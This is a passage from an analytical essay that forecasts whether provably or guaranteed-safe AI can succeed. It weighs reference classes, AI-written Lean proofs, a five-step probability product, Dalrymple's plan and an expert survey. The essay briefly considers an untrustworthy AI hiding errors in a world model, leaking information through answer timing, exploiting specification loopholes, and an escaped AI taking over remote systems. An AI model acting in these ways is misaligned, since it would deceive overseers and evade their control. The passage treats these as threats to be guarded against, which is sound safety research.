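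Dougherty gives more weight to an example from cryptocurrency. The developers of Ethereum, a network that runs financial programs, moved quickly and accepted a programming language that appealed to ordinary web programmers. Hackers have since stolen hundreds of millions of dollars through security failures. One of Ethereum's founders left and started Cardano, which is much better suited to formal verification. If proofs gave a large commercial advantage, Cardano should have overtaken Ethereum, but it hasn't. Dougherty notes that Ethereum's head start alone may explain this.

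He was not convinced that engineering always comes first, but he gave a "deeply slim chance" to any strategy that relies on AI deployments perfectly following specifications that everyone agrees are right. Such a strategy is close to rung 5 and much harder than rung 3, where engineers can often use existing theory. The Ethereum example is about adoption, so it should lower the odds that most developers will choose verified AI voluntarily. It has little bearing on whether a regulator could require a guarantee for one power grid.

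### Proofs written by AI

Since late 2025, AI has made proofs take much less work. Tegmark's November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI* reports scores that were highest when the AI only had to prove an existing program correct, and lower when it also had to write the program. Galois, the company that wrote much of the HACMS quadcopter's software, reports in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

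By August 2026 the AI needed much less management. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, with every step explicit enough for a computer to check. They took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant for the same job.

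Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The engineers then moved them to a platform with a shared map of which statements depended on which others. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening.

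In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days and had to depart significantly from the published record in 34 places. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how one of these departures avoids a problem in a published argument. Nine days later Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

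The Fermat proof is about 27 times as long as the seL4 proof, which took 11 person-years, yet it took far less time. The comparison is rough because a line of number theory is not equivalent to a line of kernel verification. Still, any low estimate for rung 2 (large critical programs verified) that was based on the labour of writing proofs should now be much higher.

The new proofs are less informative about the higher rungs, because the mathematicians already had the right statement to prove. Even in mathematics, the formal statement is not always the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and for about 38 of them the code does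 not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that the result came with checked code could easily assume so.

The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the agents proved the theorem. This is decent evidence in mathematics, because experts already believed the classification and a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

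The same reasoning fails for a safety specification, because leaving out a kind of harm makes the proof easier. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were partly right, because people still have to read and argue about the definitions even when a machine can check everything else. A safety proof also depends on whether its model matches the physical world, which no theorem about whole numbers does.

The checking software can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. The risk is manageable when several people write checkers separately. Anthropic ran its Fermat proof through two independent external checkers as well as Lean.

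### Matching the classes to the rungs

These classes mostly concern different outcomes, so averaging their success rates would be a mistake. The table matches each class to the rungs it is most informative about.

| Reference class | Record | Most informative for | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight verified systems in Fisher and colleagues | All finished and two became practical products, but the list leaves out abandoned projects | Rungs 1–2 | Raises them |
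| HACMS | No break-ins in three tests of verified vehicles | Rung 2 and simple cases of rung 3 | Raises them |
| Project Everest | Widely used parts, unfinished whole | Rung 2 | Mixed |
| Provable security in cryptography | Decades of incomplete definitions | Rungs 4–5 | Lowers them, especially for early deadlines |
| Use of formal methods since 1949 | Weak, cheap checks spread and strong proofs stayed rare | Adoption at every rung | Lowers them, but less as proofs get cheaper |
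| Engineering before theory | A few hand-picked cases on both sides | Rung 5 | Hardly any |
| AI-written proofs, 2025–2026 | Years of expected work done in weeks | Rungs 1–2 | Raises them a lot |

For rung 3, a forecaster might reasonably start near the 30% for practical products. She could raise that estimate because AI has made proofs easier to produce and HACMS worked, and lower it because the list omits abandoned projects and a grid is harder to model than a compiler. The size of each adjustment is a matter of judgement.

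Base rates are almost useless for rung 5, because nobody has produced a guarantee for a general, superhuman AI. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%, which comes only from its assumption that every success rate is equally likely.

Treating each year as a trial doesn't help much, because defensible starting years give very different results. After n years without a success, the same assumption gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) of at least one success in the next m years. If we count from Turing's proof in 1949, there have been 77 years without a success, and the chance of at least one in the nine years to 2035 is about 10%. If we count from Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto in 2023, there have been only three, and the chance is 69%.

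## Multiplying the steps of the argument

A forecaster can learn little about rungs 4 and 5 from past projects, because none of those projects had to contain a powerful AI. The alternative is an inside view, an estimate built from the particular steps by which the project would succeed or fail. Take rung 4 as the event, with a verifier deciding what frontier AI may do in certain physical domains, and let the deadline be the arrival of an AI that could cause a catastrophe if nobody guarded it. Five things have to happen:

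1. Proofs become cheap enough.
2. The world model is adequate.
3. The safety specification captures the harm.
4. The guarded system is competitive, and the people who matter adopt it.
5. All this happens in time.

The probability of success is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. So p₃ is the chance of a good specification in a world where somebody has already built an adequate world model, and where formal modelling is presumably going well.

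### Step 1: cheap proofs

Few people still dispute that proofs are getting easier to produce. Dickson accepted in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that AI would help with them, and AI agents have since finished proofs in weeks that experts expected to take years. Willison (2025) shared Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI would make formal verification mainstream.

Critics doubt whether proofs can cover the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Computers also round the numbers inside a model, so a proof that treats them as exact may not hold for the model that runs.

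Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network's output, shows why size matters. It takes a range of inputs and computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible result. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The true answer is always 0, but the method treats the two x's as if they could differ. It therefore computes a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, which contains the right answer but is much too wide.

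One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces, and ten pieces narrow the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 1,000 inputs, even cutting each range in half produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹.

Deep networks make this worse because each layer starts from the loose ranges that the previous layer produced, as *Why Intervals Break* explains. If each layer doubled the width of the ranges (an invented figure), 100 layers would make them about 10³⁰ times wider. *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* proves that interval analysis cannot be exact everywhere for any network that computes a non-invertible function, which is one that gives the same output for some different inputs.

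A commenter told Omohundro that the bounds would be vacuous for a model like Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. The computers that run such models don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. The commenter thinks an adversary who controlled these errors could steer the AI dangerously, so a useful bound has to assume that no one controls them.

Omohundro mentioned better methods, such as tracking how variables depend on each other, but his main reply was that nobody has to verify the network. Instead, he said, the AI must write a program or a simple control policy and prove that it meets the safety requirements. If it can't, then "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that large networks are intractable to verify, and says in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees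 were never meant to be about them. Dougherty, in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), calls verifying networks directly a nonstarter. He cites a 2024 attempt in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, even for toy models. At that rate, doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much computation.

So the intractability of large networks should have little effect on p₁ but should lower p₄, because the AI now has to express any action it proposes in a form that a verifier can handle.

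### Step 2: an adequate world model

Dickson supports his claim that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world, with the record of Mars missions. About half have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. His main test case is self-driving cars. Lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He reasons that such proofs would be so valuable that someone would have produced one by now if they were remotely practical.

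Dickson thinks nobody will soon have good enough models of the threats that worry people most. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, scientists would have to simulate a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A whole-body simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

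Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the true value is 20 or 49. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. She says that to show a virus can't infect people, scientists could compare every protein it makes with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, they would model a tiny patch of cell membrane to see whether the virus could get in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

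She is right that Dickson demands more precision than a guarantee needs. But a world model can be too loose, like the interval for x − x. A grid model that allows demand to take any value is certainly sound, but nobody could prove any controller safe in it. So p₂ is the chance that people can make a model loose enough to be true but still tight enough to prove a system safe.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that they can "risible" and asks for a demonstration. One of Ammann's examples, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, does not provide one. The robot learned in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified bound on its error.

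Hatfield-Dodds said that verifying the safety of DNA would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never asked for that. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the synthesiser can't make anything else. This turns a problem in virology into something more like designing a lock, which could raise p₂ a great deal. But the machine would be less useful, because it couldn't make anything new until the board approved it.

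Dickson also believes that most advocates expect a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe rightly replies that Dalrymple and colleagues let the specification allow some probability of harm. This allowance makes p₂ somewhat higher than Dickson's argument suggests.

The right value of p₂ depends mostly on the domain. Ammann recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood fields where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she rules out chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on near-future AI to argue that it is important. He admits that these are often different advocates, but a single forecaster can make the same mistake by estimating p₂ for a power grid and the value of success for preventing an AI takeover.

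### Step 3: a specification that captures the harm

Even with a good world model, someone has to write down what counts as harm. Dickson's hardest example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds suggests writing a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies ways to edit the genes of wild populations. He thinks guaranteed-safe AI has only moved the problem without solving it, and would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats they face.

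Proponents reply that a specification doesn't have to include everything people care about. In a 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly give his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Many of Dalrymple's rules would forbid an AI to cross certain boundaries, such as the surface of a person's body. These rules cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which arises inside the boundary, and Dalrymple accepts that people probably couldn't use the system to prevent deaths from it. He is optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. Segerie and Kolly warn that relying on such rules for decades could be risky.

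Harm that works through people's minds is harder to specify. One critic asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and another commenter tried to supply one by assuming that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information. An AI that can only give the unique correct answer or refuse conveys at most one bit each time, so people would be safe as long as they used it no more than N times. But nobody knows a good value for N, and the AI could leak more information by answering some questions faster than others.

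Proponents disagree about this step. Dougherty argues that a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. He expects an AI to find loopholes in any specification of human values, and even in specifications for mechanical engineering. He reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the second gap than rely fully on several imperfect layers of defence.

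### Step 4: competitiveness and adoption

The commenter who called the interval bounds vacuous also criticized Omohundro's alternative, writing that requiring a verified program for every potentially dangerous use seems "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds agrees that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks an AI that only answers questions won't stay that way, because anybody can ask it for the best next action, feed the answer to a robot, and repeat.

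Omohundro claims that an AI restricted to formal problems and proven solutions could solve any problem people want solved just as well as an unrestricted AI. This is hard to believe, since someone has to state the problem formally first, and Ammann herself excludes conversation. Her more modest case for adoption is that developers can use the same world model and specification for many AI systems, which spreads the work of building them, and that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

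She also hopes that rivals who distrust each other will value guarantees they can check for themselves. Dickson objects that checking the proof is the easy part, because a rival also has to know that the machine is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or secret back door. That would take continuous physical inspections, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the proof to a particular system, but she acknowledges that people would still have to trust the hardware.

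Competitiveness matters less if governments require the guarantee. Segerie and Kolly think Dalrymple's plan would need the major labs to stop building ever larger models for at least a year. Omohundro suspects that big changes won't begin until AI has caused disasters. So p₄ is partly a political forecast, and a disaster could change it more than years of research.

### Step 5: in time

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) cites a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. A commenter replied that the paper's programme would need at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. Started in 2024, such a project would finish between 2029 and 2034. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but expected delays from changing people's habits and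 replacing physical infrastructure, which AI can't speed up nearly as much.

Dickson thinks AI will help with modelling only when it is too late. He doubts that AGI, which he takes to mean AI at the level of a human expert, would change much, because experts have already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning. He thinks only superintelligence would, and a plan that needs superintelligence can't protect anyone from it.

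This argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem showed how much a large supply of tireless experts can do. But those agents could work entirely from written mathematics. Modelling a cell membrane or an old substation also requires measurements, and the instruments limit how quickly those can be made.

Ammann wants AI to assist human experts with modelling, not automate it completely, because an untrustworthy AI could hide an error in the model. The experts could still audit the result. That seems prudent, but it limits the speed of the work to how fast people can read the models.

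### Two invented forecasters

The numbers below are invented for illustration and represent nobody's actual views.

| Step | Optimist | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheap proofs | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2. Adequate world model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3. Specification captures the harm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 4. Competitive and adopted | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 5. In time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| **Product** | **6.8%** | **0.004%** | **about 1,700** |

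The optimist's estimate is about 1,700 times the sceptic's, though even the optimist thinks failure is far more likely than success. Neither holds an extreme view on any single step. The gap arises because they disagree moderately on several steps, and those differences multiply.

Proofs account for a factor of only 1.2 in the gap between the two forecasts. If both forecasters became certain that proofs would be easy enough to produce, the optimist's figure would rise to 7.2% and the sceptic's to 0.005%, and the ratio would still be 1,440. This is why AI's great progress in mathematics has done so little to settle the argument. It could narrow the gap only by changing the estimates for the other steps, for example if the same AI turned out to be good at building world models.

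In the earlier example, a £100 million programme breaks even at a 1% probability of success, so the optimist should fund it and the sceptic shouldn't. If the sceptic adopted the optimist's number for the world model, their overall estimate would still be only 0.04%. Adopting the optimist's numbers for any two steps would leave it at 0.32% or less. The only set of three steps that would raise it above 1% is the world model, the specification and adoption, which together give 1.9%. One impressive demonstration probably wouldn't change the sceptic's mind about all three.

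### How the product can mislead

People asked for five probabilities often judge each step on its own, which can make the product much too low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be good at formal modelling. If it does, the world model, the specification and the timing each have a 90% chance of success, and otherwise they each have a 10% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A forecaster who made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps succeeding would reach it by multiplying 50%, 82% and 89%.

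A change that makes one step more likely to succeed can make another less likely. A looser world model is more likely to be sound, but a controller that has to be safe in it will be more conservative and so less competitive. Fast AI progress makes modelling easier but leaves less time to do it.

Whether a programme is worth funding can depend on how the steps are correlated. Suppose a funder finds the optimist and the sceptic equally credible. If one of them is right about every step, her probability of success is the average of their products, 3.4%. If each step is instead an independent toss-up between their two numbers, it is 0.76%. Both calculations use the same ten numbers, but the programme that breaks even at 1% is worth funding only in the first case.

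With separate toss-ups there are 32 possible products, and their median is about 0.17%. The mean is more than four times as high because a few large products raise it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that multiplies the steps leading to an AI catastrophe, concludes from this kind of pattern that "means are misleading". It gives a better than even chance that the real risk is below 3%, although the average estimates in its survey were much higher.

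For a funder who has to accept or reject a grant today, the mean is still the right number, because expected value depends on it. If she used the median, she would ignore the few cases in which the grant is worthwhile. The spread matters if she can wait. Only five of the 32 products exceed 1%, so it may be worth spending a little to find out whether one of those five is correct before she spends £100 million.

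Adding steps also tends to lower the estimate, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was bad. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Similarly, someone who split each of the five steps above into three and gave all 15 pieces an 80% chance would get 3.5%.

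To check for this, a forecaster can estimate the final probability directly and compare it with the product. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes such a comparison for AI catastrophe, with 42 respondents. Multiplying their average answers for six steps gives 18.7%, about a fifth lower than their average direct estimate of 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the product was 29.6%, about a quarter lower than the direct estimate of 39.1%. If these gaps are typical, the multiple-stage fallacy has a modest effect compared with a disagreement of 1,700 to one.

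Finally, the product omits other routes to the same result. A route with even a 0.1% chance would be about 25 times as likely to succeed as the entire chain is by the sceptic's estimate. Other projects might achieve part of the benefit without reaching rung 4. Dougherty wants to verify critical software such as SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers, to make it harder for an escaped AI to take over. A funder should estimate the probability and value of that outcome separately.

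### Dalrymple's plan as a test of the method

Charbel and Gabin's explanation is a good test of this kind of estimate because it divides Dalrymple's plan into named hypotheses and gives dates. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which corresponds to step 2, holds that people can build a good enough simulation of the world. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is about the specification. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds that people can prove the necessary bounds on what the AI will do.

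Dalrymple agreed that the simulation would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The simulation would use infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for handling uncertainty when nobody can justify a probability. As far as Segerie and Kolly knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped invent the framework, said only three people fully understood it. The outlook for model checking was better, since the largest network that researchers could verify had grown from a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. Even so, Segerie and Kolly were unsure whether the methods would scale up within a few years.

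They listed "a lot of moving pieces" among their criticisms, but they didn't multiply any probabilities, and they still thought the plan worth pursuing. A sceptical reader found it very implausible that the simulation would be as easy as the collider, and doubted that anyone could run a provably safe robot factory this way. Another reader thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. Breaking the plan into steps showed where people disagreed, but it produced no estimate because none of them gave a probability for any hypothesis. Anyone who wants to multiply the probabilities still has to invent them all.

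The plan's most ambitious schedule had early experiments in the third quarter of 2023, including a toy version of the framework in the video game Super Mario. Labs would commit in late 2024 or 2025, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. About two years after the explanation, Segerie reviewed the progress and found that Dalrymple already had government money and famous supporters, which belonged to the third stage, but most of the first-stage experiments were still missing. Segerie called the lack of prototypes his main reason for not recommending more such projects to policymakers, and wrote that the plan was "probably not going to happen in time".

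The size of the update depends on how likely a prototype was. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 60% chance of one by then if an adequate world model is possible, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The absence of a prototype is then half as likely if such a model is possible (40%) as if it isn't (80%). By Bayes' rule, the invented optimist's probability for the world model should fall from 50% to 33%, and the product from 6.8% to 4.6%.

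The actual update should perhaps be smaller, because the test was so vague. One reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for six months had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Another noticed that Dalrymple's team seemed to be skipping video games and going straight to physical systems, though ARIA later called for a video-game version.

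### Whether theorems justify a zero

If any step is impossible, the whole product is zero, and some mathematical results look as if they might show that a step is impossible. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim (though it may decline to answer), trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

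In its simplest form, the proof uses a system A that judges whether programs always finish, and a program G that runs A on G itself. G runs forever if A answers that G always finishes, and stops at once if A gives any other answer. A safe system can't answer that G always finishes, because the answer would then be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G always finishes, but A can never give that answer, so A isn't an AGI.

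The theorem might justify a probability of zero for a very strict version of rung 5, in which a provably safe AI has to match people on every problem. It doesn't justify a zero for rungs 3 and 4. A grid controller works just as well if it declines to answer a trick question about itself, and guaranteed-safe AI depends on refusals anyway. Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions could allow all three properties together and still be useful in practice.

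Older results by Turing and others rule out a general method for proving what any given program will do. Dougherty replies that a lot of real code is simple enough to verify, and that a program whose safety depends on an unsolved problem in number theory is just bad code. A verifier can reject such a program without deciding whether it is safe.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, raises a different objection. He argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. This is a good reason never to treat the world model as certainly right, and it might justify a p₂ of 1% or less where an AI can affect almost anything. But a guarantee relative to a model doesn't require certainty about the model, so p₂ can be very low without being zero. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, a forecaster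 who started at zero would have to stay there even after watching a guarded system work for years.

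## Surveying experts

A forecaster who multiplies the five steps needs a probability for each, and can ask specialists in proofs, power grids or AI companies for estimates. A survey can show what these specialists believe and how much they disagree, but not whether they are right. Nobody has a track record on steps 4 and 5, because nothing like them has happened yet. The answers also depend heavily on the question, and the most closely related published surveys did not ask about the chance of success.

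### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closest. They wanted to know which technical work on AI reliability and security deserved more money, so they divided the field into 105 research areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers and got ratings from 53, about one in ten. Between December 2024 and March 2025, these respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

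- Importance: solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. Six of the top ten areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and theoretical work mostly scored low.

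The area called "Formal verification of AI systems" came 54th. Respondents saw it described as proving properties of AI models and algorithms themselves, such as their resistance to adversarial inputs, so its rank doesn't show what the experts think of guaranteed-safe AI. Ammann and Omohundro both say that their approach doesn't depend on verifying large networks, so they could accept a low score here without changing their views.

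"Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which ranked 45th, is a much better match. Its description mentions "guaranteed safe AI with Bayesian oracles" and world models for safe planning. A Bayesian oracle is roughly the guardrail that Bengio proposes. The survey report lists the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues as an example of work in this area, though respondents didn't see the list. The area is still broader than guaranteed-safe AI, since it would include a design that was easier to verify but had no safety specification.

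Both areas belong to a category called "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems". Between 10 and 12 people rated each of its six areas.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
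| Embedded agency (how agents reason about a world they are part of) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 71 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |

Within this category, verifiable architectures ranked first on both statements. That comparison is fairer than the overall ranking, because mostly the same dozen people must have rated all six areas. The overall rank of 45th compares their ratings with those that other specialists gave their own areas, such as evaluations. Some of those other groups were tiny, and the area ranked first overall had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

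The survey is least informative about rung 3 (a guaranteed controller deployed in one physical domain). An AI controller for a power grid would fit best under control theory, whose description covers keeping AI-driven systems stable in changing physical environments. Control theory ranked 72nd, but respondents were rating its power to prevent severe harm from AI in general, which is an odd way to judge a grid controller. Robotics had too few ratings to get a score, probably because the survey concentrated on language models.

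### Twelve people who disagreed

The experts also disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area in the survey. The variance, which measures how far the ratings spread around their average, was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. The area with the strongest consensus had variances of 0.38 and 0.20.

With only 12 raters, these figures are enough to work out nearly everything about how people answered. For n ratings,

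variance = (sum of squares − sum² / n) / (n − 1)

The 12 tractability ratings average 3.33, so they add up to 40. Their variance is 2.97, so their squares add up to 166, since (166 − 40²/12) / 11 = 2.97. Only one set of 12 whole numbers from 1 to 5 has both totals. The importance ratings add up to 47 and their squares to 213, and two sets fit those totals.

| Answer | Tractability | Importance, one possibility | Importance, the other |
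|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Agree | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Strongly disagree | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the 12 chose one of the two extremes and only two were neutral, so the average of 3.33 doesn't mean that most of them had mild opinions. Nobody was neutral on importance. Most thought that success would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and three or four thought it wouldn't.

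The disagreement about importance is odd, because respondents were supposed to assume that the problems had been solved and the solutions implemented. Taken literally, their disagreement means that even finished, working systems of this kind would do little to prevent severe harm. They may have shared Dougherty's worry that a proof can't ensure that a specification matches the world. Or they may have thought the whole idea hopeless and rated it low on both statements. We can't tell which from the scores, and the two views have very different implications for funding.

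So few ratings also make the averages imprecise. If the 12 were a random sample of a larger group of experts, the 95% confidence interval for average tractability would run from about 2.2 to 4.4. Every area in the survey has a tractability score within that range. If one respondent had switched from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on tractability, the area would have moved from 45th to 32nd.

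### What an agreement score leaves out

Neither statement was about whether guaranteed-safe AI will succeed, so 3.33, which lies 58% of the way from 1 to 5, does not imply a 58% probability of success.

A funder who reads agreement that the area is tractable as a probability of success could rank respondents in the wrong order. Suppose one respondent strongly agrees because she expects $10 million to produce an impressive toy controller within two years, but gives the approach a 0.1% chance of ever reaching rung 4, where a verifier determines what frontier AI may do in some physical domains. Another gives rung 4 a 40% chance but strongly disagrees that the area is tractable, because he thinks reaching rung 4 will take £2 billion and ten years, and that another $10 million would make no visible difference.

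The importance statement, by contrast, assumes that the solutions exist and that people are using them, so it covers the value of success but none of the five steps. Neither statement covers how likely it is that the world model is adequate, that anyone adopts the system, or that it arrives in time. Multiplying the two scores doesn't fill this gap. The product isn't even a stable measure of promise, because it depends on how the organisers happened to number the answers. "Access control and interface hardening" ranks just above verifiable architectures, but it would rank below them if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4.

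O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards small, quick projects. They wanted to show the value of near-term contributions rather than "grand-challenge"-style bets. Guaranteed-safe AI is one of the clearest grand challenges in the field. Someone could reasonably rate a further $10 million as useless because it is too little, or because ARIA's £59m would already have paid for the best projects.

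The survey is also dated, since it closed in March 2025, before AI agents could write long proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Respondents asked today might well be more optimistic about proofs, but it is less obvious that they would change their ratings of these two areas, because verifying a library doesn't require verifying a neural network or modeling the physical world.

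### Who chooses to answer

The organisers mainly invited the first author of each paper they had picked as an example of an area, and added other specialists. Dalrymple and Bengio should therefore both have received invitations, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether they or their co-authors replied. With only 12 raters, their replies could matter a good deal. Without two of the five people who answered "strongly agree" on tractability, the average would fall from 3.33 to 3.0.

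Respondents then chose their own categories. Someone who regards provable safety as a waste of time is less likely to describe it as their field, and less likely to spend ten minutes rating it. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of all qualified experts favour the approach, and that supporters are three times as likely as the others to answer. Supporters will then make up half of the respondents:

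(0.25 × 3) / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 50%

Inviting more people wouldn't help, because the same thing would happen in a larger sample. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents to report their areas of expertise, so that analysts can check whether people favour their own work.

The bias could also run the other way, since specialists know the obstacles in their field better than outsiders do, and the people who rated provable safety were clearly not all supporters. The category also grouped control engineers with decision theorists, and the two may judge a mathematical theory of safety by very different standards. That might explain some of the disagreement, though we can't confirm this from the published averages.

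Few respondents were well placed to judge adoption. Of the 43 who described themselves, 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise and 7% gave public policy or governance. Only one worked mainly for a government. If adoption is largely a political matter, a panel like this could be excellent at predicting whether proofs will become cheap to produce, but no better than a layperson who follows the news at predicting whether a regulator will require them.

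### Security specialists and the machines that run AI

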